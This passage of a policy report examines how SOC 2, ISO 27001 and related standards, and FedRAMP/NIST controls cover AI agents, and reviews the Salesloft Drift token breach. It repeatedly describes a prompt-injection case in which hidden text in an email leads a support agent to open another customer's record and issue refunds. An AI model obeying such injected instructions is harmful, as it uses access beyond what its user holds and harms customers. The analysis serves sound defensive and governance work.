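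Under control 8.15, on logging, the company should consider recording user IDs, files accessed, the use of privileges and transactions. After the attack with hidden white text, such a log would show the agent's token, the second customer's record and three refunds. It would not show the cause unless the company had also kept the email and the agent's instructions, which the control does not list. Control 8.16 recommends comparing activity with a baseline, such as the usual time, place and frequency of access. One extra lookup among thousands would not stand out, but the guidance is broad enough to support an alert that compares the email's sender with the customer record opened, like Company B's in the SOC 2 example.

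Annex A also requires security testing during development (control 8.29) but lets the company choose the tests, so ten polite customer questions could again count as a test.

### Cloud computing as the previous new risk

Cloud computing shows how long a new technology can take to get its own control. The 2013 edition of ISO 27002 had no heading for cloud computing, according to the contents list in ISO/IEC's marked-up comparison of the two editions. The risks were already known by then, since the White House had set up FedRAMP for cloud services in December 2011. ISO and IEC first published a supplement, ISO 27017, which gives guidance on applying the ISO 27002 controls to cloud services.

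According to JIPDEC's *ISO/IEC 27000 ファミリー規格について* (2025), a Japanese progress report on the committee's work, the committee reviewed both standards in April 2016, favoured revising ISO 27002 and left ISO 27001 alone. It studied the options until a vote in November 2017 and began the revision in April 2018. The new ISO 27002 came out in February 2022 with a control on cloud services, 5.23. ISO 27001 then needed a new edition to bring its Annex A into line. The deadlines come from *Transition Requirements for ISO/IEC 27001:2022* (2023) by the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which coordinates the bodies that vouch for certifiers.

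| Step | Date | Since previous step | Since October 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 editions published | October 2013 | – | – |
| ISO 27017 supplement | 2015 | About 2 years | About 2 years |
| Revision of ISO 27002 begins | April 2018 | 2 to 3 years | 4 years 6 months |
| ISO 27002 with a cloud control | February 2022 | 3 years 10 months | 8 years 4 months |
| ISO 27001 with the same control | 25 October 2022 | 8 months | 9 years |
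| Deadline for certifiers to stop issuing or renewing 2013 certificates | 30 April 2024 | 18 months | 10 years 6 months |
| Last 2013 certificates end | 31 October 2025 | 18 months | 12 years |

The standards lag was nearly fourteen years, counting from the FedRAMP memorandum, which is a late date for the first public description of the risk. Almost eleven years passed before the new Annex A appeared, and the other three were the grace period. The audit calendar added no further delay, because companies had to finish their transition audits before the deadline. ISO 27001 is quicker than SOC 2 in this respect.

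Certified companies did not have to wait for any of this. The 2013 edition already had controls on supplier relationships, and a company could treat its cloud provider as a supplier. It could also add its own controls, based on ISO 27017, to its statement of applicability. IAF similarly wrote that the impact of the 2022 edition on certified organisations "need not be significant", since a company comparing its controls with the new list might find nothing missing.

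The minimum audit time reflects that view. Certifiers had to spend at least half a day on the transition if they combined it with a recertification, and at least one day otherwise. In that time they had to examine the company's gap analysis, its updated statement of applicability and any of the 11 new controls it had adopted. IAF did not let them rely on documents alone, particularly for technical controls. A day may be plenty for a company that had managed its cloud risks properly since 2013, but otherwise it gives the certifier time to read the new cloud policy and not to check whether anyone follows it.

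The cloud control helps a little with agents. A company that rents a language model over the internet is using a cloud service, and the guidance suggests considering a contract term that requires advance notice of substantial changes. With such a term, the subscription company would be told before the model's maker replaced the model behind its support agent, and could test the new one first.

The supplement's revision was still a draft open to comment in September 2025. JIPDEC expected a final draft in March 2026, four years after the version of ISO 27002 it was meant to match.

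### Where the work on AI security stands

ISO and IEC now have a standard that covers prompt injection, ISO/IEC 27090. The committee started work on it in 2022 and published it on 14 October 2026, according to IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026) and the catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute, ISS, *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026). That was four years and one month after Willison's post and within weeks of the AICPA's draft.

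The standard covers at least a dozen kinds of attack, including data poisoning, model theft and prompt injection. It spends about a page on each, explaining how the attack works, what it can lead to, and how to detect and reduce it. IsecT criticises the standard for concentrating on deliberate attacks and largely ignoring accidents and insiders. It would offer little help with an agent that refunds the wrong customer by mistake.

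The more important limit is that ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance. A company can obtain or keep an ISO 27001 certificate without following it, so its publication does not end the standards lag. But it does give the subscription company a recognised source to cite when it adds agent controls to its statement of applicability, and an auditor can cite the same source when asking why agent controls are missing.

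A binding control would have to come through the next revision of ISO 27002 and Annex A. ISS's catalogue entry, *ISO/IEC PWI 27002* (2026), shows a preliminary work item dated 11 June 2026, a stage before any formal drafting. *Generic infosec controls* (IsecT, 2026), written from inside the committee, reports that about 4% of its roughly 800 experts, or some 32 people, replied to the first consultation. AI governance and security was among the most popular suggestions for new controls. The committee planned to discuss these replies in September, then ask about changes to existing controls and guidance and consider the answers in March 2027. IsecT expects several more years of drafting after that.

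The last revision gives a rough timeline. If drafting starts in March 2027 and every stage takes as long as it did for the 2022 edition, ISO 27002 would appear in January 2031, the matching Annex A would follow in September 2031, and the old certificates would end in September 2034, twelve years after Willison's post. The new edition would cover agents only if the committee adopts an AI control that deals with them. The revision could move faster, but nothing in the schedule so far suggests it will.

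An amendment might be quicker than a new edition. ISO and IEC amended ISO 27001 in February 2024 to add text on climate change, as they did for all their management standards. IAF notes that the rules allow at most two such documents before a new edition is needed, so there seems to be room for one more. As of December 2025, JIPDEC's table listed no revision of ISO 27001 in progress, and the published plans for ISO 27002 do not mention an amendment on agents.

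### ISO 42001 and the certificate for managing AI

A company can already get an AI-specific certificate under ISO 42001, which sets requirements for an AI management system. Its approach resembles that of ISO 27001, with a reference annex of 38 AI controls. A separate 2025 standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for the certifiers, including their auditors' competence and the length of audits, according to ai-era.pages.dev's *ISO/IEC 42001*.

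An auditor working to ISO 42001 would ask who at the subscription company is responsible for the support agent, how the company assessed the agent's risks and whether it acted on the results. These questions are worthwhile because an agent that nobody is responsible for is unlikely to have sensible limits. But the auditor is examining the company's management and does not have to test the agent with hostile emails. If the model's maker replaced the model the following week, the agent might become much easier to manipulate without any change to the management system or its certificate.

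Holding both ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 certificates does not ensure that a company has addressed prompt injection. ISO 42001 includes no technical security controls and leaves them to ISO 27001, according to ai-era.pages.dev. Annex A of ISO 27001, however, has no control specific to AI. The advice on prompt injection is in ISO/IEC 27090, which neither certificate requires a company to use. A conscientious company would use all three standards together, but a company could pass both audits without reading ISO/IEC 27090.

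### Can a risk-based standard go out of date?

Defenders of ISO 27001 can argue that its age hardly matters because the binding requirement is to find and treat risks, including new ones. Another Annex A control, 5.7, requires the company to collect and analyse information about threats, and by 2026 any reasonable search would turn up prompt injection. A company that runs an agent and has never considered the attack already fails to meet the 2022 edition. The latest overview of the standards (ISO/IEC, 2026) supports this reading, since it lists ISO 27002 under the heading "Candidate necessary information security controls".

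The statement of applicability treats controls listed in Annex A differently from unlisted ones. A company that leaves out a listed control must give a written reason, which an auditor can read and challenge. It can leave out an unlisted control, such as a cap on an agent's refunds, without writing anything. The auditor then has to notice the omission on their own and show that the risk assessment was inadequate.

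The rules for certifiers have the same effect. IAF requires an audit team to know all the controls in ISO 27002 and how companies implement them. The rulebook for certifiers has an annex tied to the controls in ISO 27001's Annex A, and certifiers had until 31 March 2026 to move to the version that matches the 2022 list (IAF). An auditor with a few days on site and 93 familiar controls to cover will tend to spend the time on those, and so will a client whose aim is to pass.

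The experts consulted on ISO 27002 seem to know the list has this much influence, since they asked for AI controls to be written in even though companies are already free to add them. According to IsecT, two respondents (one of them IsecT's own writer) pointed out that ISO 27002 does not explicitly state the risks its controls are meant to reduce, which makes it hard to justify a new control. This omission also makes the list a poor substitute for a risk assessment, because a company can work through all 93 controls without asking what could go wrong with its agent.

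This argument rests on incentives. Better evidence would be a count of how many certified companies that run agents list any agent controls beyond those in Annex A. If most do, the defenders are right and the revision cycle matters little. The incentives make a low count more likely. In that case, the main failure for agents under ISO 27001 is that companies don't carry out their duty to assess risk, and the lack of an entry for agents in Annex A, the list people actually use, makes that failure worse.

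IsecT has proposed shortening ISO 27002 to a summary that refers readers to specialist standards on topics such as cloud and AI security, so that separate teams could update each one. That would speed up the guidance, although ISO/IEC 27090 took four years even with its own team. A buyer can act sooner by asking the supplier for its statement of applicability and checking whether it mentions the agent. If every control listed comes from Annex A, the buyer can ask to see the risk assessment used to decide that no others were necessary.

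## FedRAMP and the NIST control catalogue behind it

Suppliers have less say in what they must prove under FedRAMP than under SOC 2 or ISO 27001. On the older path, Rev5, an outside assessor tests the supplier against a fixed list of controls, often several hundred. The controls come from a catalogue that NIST writes for federal computer systems. A new rule about AI agents would normally pass through two government bodies before it reached a supplier's assessment. The newer path, 20x, replaces the account of each control with short statements of what a secure service achieves.

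### From the catalogue to the agency

NIST's catalogue is Special Publication 800-53, and its current edition, Revision 5, dates from September 2020. Most controls are a sentence or a short list with blanks to fill in. The account management control, for example, requires a review of accounts but leaves the frequency blank. FedRAMP picks a set of controls, or baseline, for each class of service and fills in some of the blanks. Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Controls* counts 156 controls in the 2023 baseline for what is now Class B, 323 for Class C and 410 for Class D, which covers mission-critical services. The 2026 rules adjusted these baselines, so the current numbers may differ.

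An independent assessor then tests the service. Some controls need testing every year, and according to FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026), assessments must cover every applicable control at least once every three years. An agency that wants to use the service relies on the assessor's results.

### How long Revision 5 took to reach suppliers

The move to Revision 5 shows how slowly this chain can work. FedRAMP's *Rev. 5 Baselines Have Been Approved and Released!* (2023) announced the release of the matching baselines at the end of May 2023. FedRAMP's transition plan (2023) gave suppliers until 1 September to work out what they had to change, and tied the tests to each supplier's yearly assessment. A supplier with an assessment due before 15 December 2023 could be assessed under the old controls and then under the new ones a year later. FedRAMP's *Rev 5 Transition Overview Presentation* explains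 that the program preferred this to postponing the assessment.

| Step | Date | Time since Revision 5 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST publishes Revision 5 | September 2020 | – |
| FedRAMP's matching baselines take effect | 30 May 2023 | 2 years 8 months |
| Suppliers' transition plans fall due | 1 September 2023 | 3 years |
| AWS's scheduled assessments | January to June 2024 | 3 years 4 months to 3 years 9 months |
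| Latest first test for a supplier already in the program | About December 2024 | 4 years 3 months |

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, didn't expect its approval letters until the last quarter of 2024, months after its assessors had finished. Suppliers partway through a first application in May 2023 could finish under the old controls, so some may have taken even longer.

Of the 51 months in the table, 32 passed before FedRAMP released its baselines. During that time anyone could read NIST's new controls, but FedRAMP did not require suppliers to follow them. The standards lag for any particular risk was longer, because NIST also needed time to write the control.

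FedRAMP has since become much faster. It proposed changes to the Rev5 baselines on 19 March 2026 and published its new rules about three months later, on 24 June (FedRAMP, 2026). This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the 2026 changes adjusted an existing list, while in 2023 suppliers had to move to a new edition of the catalogue and rewrite their whole application package.

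### The support agent under Revision 5

Suppose the subscription company wants to sell to agencies and applies for Class C, and the assessed service includes its support agent. FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance* gives the text of each control and the classes it applies to. Several controls explicitly cover software, while others make sense only for a person.

| Control | Classes | Fit with the support agent |
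|---|---|---|
| AC-2, account management | B, C, D | Covers its account, but the events that prompt removal are mostly about staff |
| AC-2(9), shared accounts | C, D | Covers a shared account, on conditions the company sets |
| AC-5, separation of duties | C, D | Assumes a person: it concerns the "duties of individuals" |
| AC-6, least privilege | C, D | Covers software that acts for a user |
| AC-6(8), privilege levels for code | D | Covers software with more privileges than its user |
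| IA-2, authentication of staff | B, C, D | Covers software acting for staff, but the multi-factor rules assume a person |
| IA-4 and IA-5, identifiers and credentials | B, C, D | Cover a "service" as well as an individual |
| IA-12, identity proofing | C, D | Assumes a person with identity documents |

AC-2 requires the company to define which types of account it allows, and to approve, monitor and review accounts. That is enough to get an agent's account recorded. The company must also tell account managers when "users are terminated or transferred" or when an individual's need to know changes, but these triggers fit employees better than agents. AC-2 has no equivalent trigger for when someone gives an agent a new tool, only a general clause on monitoring.

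A related rule, AC-2(3), requires the company to disable accounts that no longer belong to "a user or individual". If the agent runs on a support supervisor's account and the supervisor leaves, the company has to disable that account, and the agent stops answering email. The rule could therefore help by accident, because somebody would then learn whose account the agent had been using.

AC-6 limits users, "or processes acting on behalf of users", to the access their tasks require. The agent is such a process, but the control does not specify which user it acts for. If it acts for the customer who sent the email, it needs only that customer's record, which is more or less the limit David C recommends. If it acts for the support department, it arguably needs the whole database. An assessor who accepted the second reading could pass an agent that any stranger can use against other customers.

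AC-6(8) comes closest to addressing the confused deputy problem. It requires that software not run with more privileges than the person using it, though someone would still have to decide whether a customer who sends an email is "using" the agent. FedRAMP applies the control to all software "except software explicitly documented", so the company could document the agent as an exception. The control also applies only to Class D, so the company's Class C assessment would not include it.

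Class C does include AC-6(10), which forbids ordinary users from executing privileged functions and requires a test every year. A stranger whose hidden text makes the agent pay out three refunds has, in effect, executed a privileged function. This control is probably the strongest basis in the baseline for testing the agent with hostile email, but that test will happen only if the assessor thinks of it.

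Authentication is easier because IA-4 and IA-5 require someone to authorise an identifier for a service and manage its credentials. A Class C rule, IA-5(7), also forbids unencrypted passwords or keys inside application code. The catalogue has a control specifically for authenticating services, IA-9, but FedRAMP's guidance doesn't list it under any class. IA-4 and IA-5 cover enough to make that omission less important, but an assessor who wants the agent and the billing system to have separate identities must argue for this from more general wording.

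So Revision 5 covers the agent's account and credentials, and also its permissions if the assessor reads AC-6 strictly, but it covers little of the agent's behaviour. The weaker Class B requires account management but not AC-6, so a Class B supplier doesn't have to prove least privilege for any user, human or non-human.

### Indicators in place of controls

The 20x path uses Key Security Indicators. Each is a sentence describing a result, with a list of related controls from NIST's catalogue. The indicator on nonhuman identities, "Securing Non-User Authentication", appears in FedRAMP's *Identity and Access Management* (2026). Under it, a supplier must use "appropriately secure" ways of authenticating the accounts and services that no person logs in to, and must keep reviewing them, but the indicator doesn't define "appropriately secure".

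The supplier works out what the phrase means for its own service. The pilot rules in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2025) required suppliers to write a short summary for each indicator, listing the pass/fail criteria, the systems covered, the automated checks and how often they ran, and any manual checks. The subscription company might decide that every software credential must expire within an hour and belong to only one program. A script could then query the customer database every hour, find the agent's token, check both conditions and write the result to a file that an agency's software can read. FedScoop reports that, under the 2026 rules, suppliers are expected to use this kind of automation to update their certification packages as changes occur.

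Another indicator, which calls for least-privileged, just-in-time authorization "for all user and non-user accounts and services", helps more with the agent's real weakness. Just-in-time authorization grants a permission when a task needs it and withdraws it afterwards. The support agent could receive access to the sender's record when an email arrives and lose it once the reply goes out. A hidden instruction to fetch somebody else's record would then fail, even if the agent tried to follow it. The indicator does not prescribe this design, but a supplier would struggle to show that a permanent token for the whole database meets it.

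On 13 October 2026 FedRAMP added to the lists of related controls for these indicators but did not change the indicators' wording. The indicator on non-user authentication now lists the rule on shared accounts, and the one on just-in-time access lists AC-6(8), the Class D rule on overprivileged software. The additions may prepare for a 20x version of Class D, which FedRAMP is still piloting. Listing a control as related does not by itself oblige a Class C supplier to implement it.

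By contrast, the 2026 text drops the word "automatically" from the indicator on suspicious activity. The December 2025 version began "Automatically disable or otherwise secure accounts with privileged access", and the duty itself remains. The change may matter little for an employee's account, but an agent that answers hundreds of emails an hour can leak many records before somebody finds the right person to switch it off.

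FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) gives Class A suppliers a much shorter list of seven indicators. It includes automated account management and passwordless login for users, but omits the indicator on non-user authentication. A company that enters at Class A with its SOC 2 report would therefore not have to address that indicator, even though its agent may hold the most powerful token in the service.

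### The pilots and the 2026 rules

FedRAMP tested the indicators before opening 20x to everyone. Its second pilot ran from 18 November 2025 to the end of March 2026 and produced 14 qualifying submissions (FedRAMP, 2026). The first group of suppliers, limited to three, received pilot authorizations on 6 March, and six more had theirs by 27 April. FedRAMP's recap praises the approach for freeing security teams from "the tyranny of checkbox compliance and performative security". It also reports that assessors did not know how deeply to test or how much of a service to cover.

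The recap is the organiser's own account of a small, selected group. Entry was open only to suppliers that had passed the first pilot, AI services that FedRAMP had prioritised and a few kinds of compliance tool. The recap covers speed and the participants' impressions but doesn't compare the faults assessors found under 20x with those they found under Rev5, so it can't show whether the new method makes services safer.

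There is a little outside evidence on nonhuman identities. Teleport, which sells access software and so has an interest in the finding, quotes the assessor Coalfire as saying that machine-to-machine authentication was the most consistent gap in its 20x preparation work. The usual failures were fixed keys in software build systems, service tokens that never expire, and credentials shared by several programs. A support agent using an old API key would have the same problems. Assessors seem to have looked for them because an indicator mentions non-user accounts.

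The Consolidated Rules for 2026, launched on 24 June, turned 20x from a pilot into a regular path. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) sets out the calendar:

- Class A applications opened on 3 August 2026, and those for Classes B and C on 31 August.
- The rules become mandatory for everyone on 1 January 2027, including suppliers certified under Rev5.
- FedRAMP stops accepting applications for new Rev5 certifications on 11 June 2027.

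Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* (2026) predicts that existing Rev5 certifications will end by the close of 2028. FedRAMP announced the first full 20x certification at Class C on 2 November 2026, nine weeks after applications opened.

FedRAMP has kept editing the rules since the launch. The changelog lists twelve releases between 25 June and 1 December. Most are corrections and clarifications, several of them made in response to public comments. A few changed what suppliers must do. In September, FedRAMP moved a grace date for four Rev5 rules on certification packages from January to July 2027. In October, it made reporting metrics on the indicators a recommendation instead of a requirement for Class B, so a supplier with a documented reason can skip them. None of the releases adds a rule about AI agents. FedRAMP can evidently change a requirement within weeks, so a slow process no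 longer explains why it hasn't added one.

### Does faster evidence help?

Frequent checks find faults sooner. If an engineer widens the support agent's permissions and forgets to undo the change, a yearly assessment that always spots such changes would find it after six months on average, and an hourly script after half an hour. A company that must prove its settings every day also has less reason to tidy them up just before the assessor arrives.

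The gain disappears if the check looks at something else. Let T be the time between checks and p the chance that one check reveals a fault that is there. If the fault appears at a random moment and the checks are independent, the average time to find it is

T × (1/p − 1/2)

This gives the six months and the half hour above when p is 1, but when p is 0, no value of T helps. The hourly script would run 8,760 times a year and could report every time that the agent's token was valid, short-lived and unique, even in the hour when the agent sent a customer's record to a stranger.

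But the same formula shows how well 20x would suit a test of behaviour. Suppose an agent obeys 0.5% of hostile emails, the lowest rate in Dziemian and colleagues' contest. An auditor who sends 25 such emails once a year would take about eight years on average to see a failure. A script that sends a new one every hour would take about eight days. The real figures would differ, since attacks resemble one another and the supplier would have to keep inventing new ones. Even so, hourly tests would find failures several hundred times faster, and a 20x supplier already has to build most of the systems needed to run scheduled checks and publish the results.

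No indicator requires that script. The current set in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) covers automated testing of changes, central logging, key rotation, and vulnerabilities in third-party software, but has no specific measure of how an agent responds to injected text. A supplier could choose to add the test under the indicator on changes, or it could automate only ten polite customer questions and report that every test passed.

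### NIST's work on agents

NIST has three projects that could eventually supply better rules. None of them binds a supplier today.

The most developed of these concerns identity. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a demonstration project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems from commercial products. The paper asks the public how a company can establish least privilege for an agent whose actions it cannot fully predict, how an agent can prove that it has authority for a particular action, and which controls prevent prompt injection and which limit the damage afterwards. The project would build on existing standards such as OAuth and link each agent's actions to both the agent's own identity and the person who delegated the authority.

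The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of Galluzzo's (2026) conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In November the project was still being planned. NIST had meanwhile published two blog posts on the subject: *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), on why agents need a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The final product would be a practice guide, which companies could copy or ignore. It might not suit the support agent at first, because the project would begin with agents for internal work and leave public-facing ones for later.

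In September NIST (2026) completed a narrower piece of work, its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens. The February paper already included plans to use them. The guidelines give agencies and cloud suppliers recommendations on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*). They protect the agent's OAuth token, like any other, from theft and forgery, but the attack on the support agent works without stealing or forging a token.

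Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the government had no unified system across agencies for establishing an AI agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation runs the second project, the AI Agent Standards Initiative. It began early in 2026 with a request for information on securing agents, which closed on 9 March, and a series of listening sessions (Pillsbury). It aims to help industry write technical standards so that agents are secure and work with one another's systems. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* calls the planned output "voluntary guidelines". Pillsbury, a law firm, advises clients to take part early because such standards may later influence procurement and supervision. That seems right, though it could take years. The initiative has not yet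 set a requirement that an assessor could test.

The third project, a series of AI overlays that NIST proposed in August 2025, is the closest to FedRAMP. An overlay adapts controls from SP 800-53 to a particular kind of system. The proposal included one overlay for single agents and one for several agents working together. An overlay for agents might define "atypical usage" for an account that is active all night, or treat the arrival of a new tool like an employee's change of job. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) puts the volume on agents last of five. NIST meant to issue the first two volumes as drafts by June 2026 and finish the series in 2027, if it had the staff and money.

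NIST appears to be behind on its control overlays for AI agents. In October 2026, its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed both agent overlays as proposed use cases, and the only overlay text available was a January outline for predictive AI. The latest update on the page was the project's new name, which follows an executive order requiring agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

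A finished overlay would not bind suppliers until FedRAMP adopted it. Suppose NIST publishes the agent volume in December 2027. At the speed of the Revision 5 transition, FedRAMP would adopt it in August 2030 and the last existing suppliers would have to comply in March 2032, nine and a half years after Willison described prompt injection. At the speed of the 2026 rules, with three months from proposal to publication and six more until the rule is mandatory, it would bind suppliers in September 2028, six years after his description. The faster schedule is more plausible given how FedRAMP works now, but it still depends on NIST meeting a deadline that already looks doubtful.

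### Flexible outcomes or explicit requirements

FedRAMP has good reasons to leave agents out of the text. Nobody knows the best defence against prompt injection, and a rule that required a particular kind of email filter could be obsolete before the first assessment. NIST's old advice on changing passwords shows how long a specific rule can outlive the reasons for it. A general indicator lets a supplier adopt a better defence as soon as it appears. The call for just-in-time access to "all" non-user accounts also covers agents already, and should still apply to whatever replaces them. The pilot participants also apparently did more useful work once they could design their own evidence.

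One argument for explicit requirements is that suppliers otherwise fill in the gaps themselves. Under 20x, the supplier proposes what "appropriately secure" means, and the pilot's assessors were unsure how far to challenge that definition. An agency that distrusts the result generally cannot demand more evidence, though a private buyer could. Some state laws also name FedRAMP among the frameworks that can give a company a legal defence after a breach, so a gap in its requirements can have effects well beyond federal buyers.

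Much depends on whether assessors will apply general wording to agents without being told to. Coalfire's experience suggests that explicit wording helps. Assessors found bad machine credentials under an indicator that mentions non-user accounts, and they might not have looked if it had referred only to accounts in general. This is weak evidence, because it is one firm's observation in a vendor's blog, with no comparison from before the indicator existed. The confusion over depth of testing also suggests that explicit wording helps.

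The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because a rule can specify the risk without prescribing a remedy. For example, FedRAMP could add an indicator requiring that an agent that reads text from outsiders cannot use permissions those outsiders lack. The supplier would have to test this persistently with new injected instructions and report the failure rate. It could meet the requirement with just-in-time tokens, a fixed limit in ordinary code or a method not yet invented. FedRAMP would need to define what counts as an agent and set a sensible failure threshold, since requiring zero failures would encourage suppliers to run easy tests. These drafting problems are real, but smaller than the ones FedRAMP solved when it replaced hundreds of controls with a few dozen sentences.

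FedRAMP also doesn't have to wait for NIST, since it writes the indicators itself and plans to update its rules every year. If it published this indicator in June 2027 with the same grace period as in 2026, suppliers would have to meet it from the start of January 2028, within a day or so of the new SOC 2 criteria.

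## Stolen tokens and a hijacked AI tool: the Salesloft Drift and Binance breaches

In August 2025, attackers stole OAuth tokens from Salesloft's AI chat agent, Drift, and used them to access Salesforce, where Drift's customers kept records about their own customers. Testing the agent with hostile text would not have prevented this, because the attackers didn't try to mislead it. In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by using one of its internal AI tools. Both companies have published findings, so we can compare what went wrong with the rules in SOC 2, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP.

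### From a GitHub account to customers' records

Salesloft, which makes sales software, acquired the AI chatbot company Drift in 2024, according to The Record. Companies connected the chatbot to their other systems to track conversations with customers. For each connection, a company gave Drift an OAuth token or an API key, so Drift held working credentials for the systems of hundreds of companies.

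Salesloft hired Mandiant, an incident-response firm that Google owns, to investigate. Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the company's public page on security, includes a summary of the findings. Combined with Google's own advisory, it gives this timeline:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | The intrusion begins |
| March to June | Attackers use Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code |
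| By 8 August | They enter Drift's Amazon cloud environment and take customers' OAuth tokens |
| 8 to 18 August | They copy data from customers' Salesforce systems |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's tokens |
| 28 August | Google warns that other Drift connections are also affected |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| 16 September | Drift comes back online |

In the GitHub account, the attackers downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. Mandiant found that they used personal access tokens, which let a program act as a particular GitHub user, to explore the account and look for secrets. They also took secrets from environment variables, the settings a program reads when it starts. One of those secrets may have let them into Drift's cloud environment, but Mandiant does not say so in its summary or explain how the attackers got into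 GitHub. In September, CyberScoop listed how they got into GitHub among the details Salesloft was withholding.

Salesloft denied that a weakness in Drift had caused the thefts, according to SecurityWeek. That seems true of the chatbot, which the attackers did not need to manipulate, but it is less convincing for the cloud environment where Drift kept its customers' tokens.

### What the tokens opened

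The tokens let the attackers query Salesforce as if they were Drift. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reproduces some of the queries. The attackers first counted each company's accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases. They then exported records, including users' names, email addresses, phone numbers and last login dates.

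The attackers mainly wanted more credentials, so they searched the stolen data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Support cases are a good place to look because people paste passwords into them when asking for help. A company could therefore lose control of its cloud systems because of an old help desk message.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) in August that it knew of more than 700 organisations potentially affected by the breach. The Hacker News reported that 22 companies had confirmed by early September that they were affected. The higher figure may include companies that lost nothing, and the lower one leaves out any affected companies that had not yet investigated or chose not to say so publicly.

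Salesloft at first indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. Google then found that on 9 August an attacker had also used tokens for Drift Email to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Elastic, a software company, had received no notice that the breach affected it, but it checked for itself and found that its Salesforce data was untouched and one of its email accounts had been exposed through Drift Email.

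### Cutting off access

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. A refresh token lets a program obtain new access tokens without asking the user again, so revoking only the access tokens would have achieved little. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app marketplace.

Salesloft then asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which in hindsight was too early. The company said at the time that it saw no continuing malicious activity, but Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion runs until 5 September. Customers who reconnected promptly gave new tokens to a platform that investigators had not yet cleared. On 28 August, Google advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

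API keys were harder to revoke. Salesloft could invalidate OAuth tokens centrally by changing the keys that identified Drift as an application, but customers who had connected Drift to another service with an API key had to revoke the key in that service themselves. Salesloft was still urging customers to do this in early September, about two weeks after the first revocation.

Customers also had to know which connections they had. Workday, which sells HR and finance software, learned of the problem on 23 August. It disconnected Drift, invalidated its tokens and began removing related integrations, then started checking which of its own suppliers used Drift. A company with no inventory of nonhuman identities would have had to compile one during the emergency.

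### What Salesloft and Drift advertised

In July 2025, a month before the thefts, Salesloft's *Security & Compliance* page advertised yearly SOC 2 Type 2 examinations of the Salesloft and Drift platforms, as well as certification under ISO 27001 and ISO 27701, a related privacy standard. The page did not mention FedRAMP.

The SOC 2 examinations thus covered the product whose tokens the attackers stole. The scope of the ISO 27001 certificate is less clear, since the page called it Salesloft's certification and did not specify whether it covered Drift. Drift's *Security Addendum*, the contract terms in use in May 2024, offered customers a SOC 2 Type 2 report on request but promised only safeguards "consistent with" accepted practices such as ISO 27001, a promise a company can make without being certified.

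Drift also had an entry, the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Drift* (2019), in a public registry of suppliers' security answers. The entry was a self-assessment last renewed in March 2022, more than three years before the attackers used the tokens.

None of this shows that the audits were poor. A Type 2 report available to buyers in July 2025 covered a period that had already ended, so it could reveal little or nothing about an intrusion that began in March. Salesloft was making the same SOC 2 and ISO claims in November 2026. To learn how the auditors judged the months of the intrusion, a buyer needs the report for that period.

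The breach also doesn't show that certification is useless. Suppose 900 of 1,000 similar suppliers have a SOC 2 report, and 2% of them suffer a breach in a given year, compared with 4% of the other 100. Suppliers with a report would then account for 18 of the 22 breaches, or about 82%, even though their risk was half as high. Measuring the effect of certification requires comparing breach rates, which some researchers have tried to do for small firms, hospitals and banks.

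### Which rules failed at Drift

No rule seems to have been missing. For each known failure, at least one of the three regimes already had relevant wording.

| Failure | Existing wording | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers use the GitHub account for months | SOC 2's criterion on monitoring for anomalies | Control existed and failed |
| Programmers leave secrets in code | FedRAMP's ban on unencrypted keys in code | Unapplied rule |
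| Attackers reach customers' tokens in Drift's cloud environment | SOC 2's criterion on least privilege | Control existed and failed, or did not cover software |
| The tokens work from unfamiliar internet addresses | ISO 27002's guidance on the usual place of access | Unapplied rule |

Judging by its advertised certificates, Salesloft was not bound by FedRAMP, so the second row shows only that the rule existed, not that Salesloft had to follow it. The evidence of the failure itself comes from the repairs Mandiant listed, which include replacing secrets found in code, adding tools to keep new ones out, and ending the use of personal access tokens to access GitHub.

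The cloud environment is harder to judge. Before the breach, Salesloft advertised multi-factor authentication, approval groups and time-limited sessions for access to its production systems. Those measures work well when an employee logs in. If the attackers used a secret copied from a program's settings, they may have bypassed all three, and the rule would be unapplied because it was enforced less strictly for software than for people. If they took over an employee's session, the control failed. Afterwards, Salesloft reduced privileges "to the lowest levels necessary", although it had already advertised a principle of "least access required".

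The clearest missed opportunity was checking where the connections came from. Salesloft told customers that all genuine Drift traffic came from a known set of internet addresses. Of the 20 suspicious addresses that Larsen and colleagues published, 18 were exits from Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. A sales chatbot has no reason to connect through Tor. Many companies would raise an alert if an employee did so, and they could have done the same for Drift or blocked unknown addresses, as Clari now recommends to its own customers.

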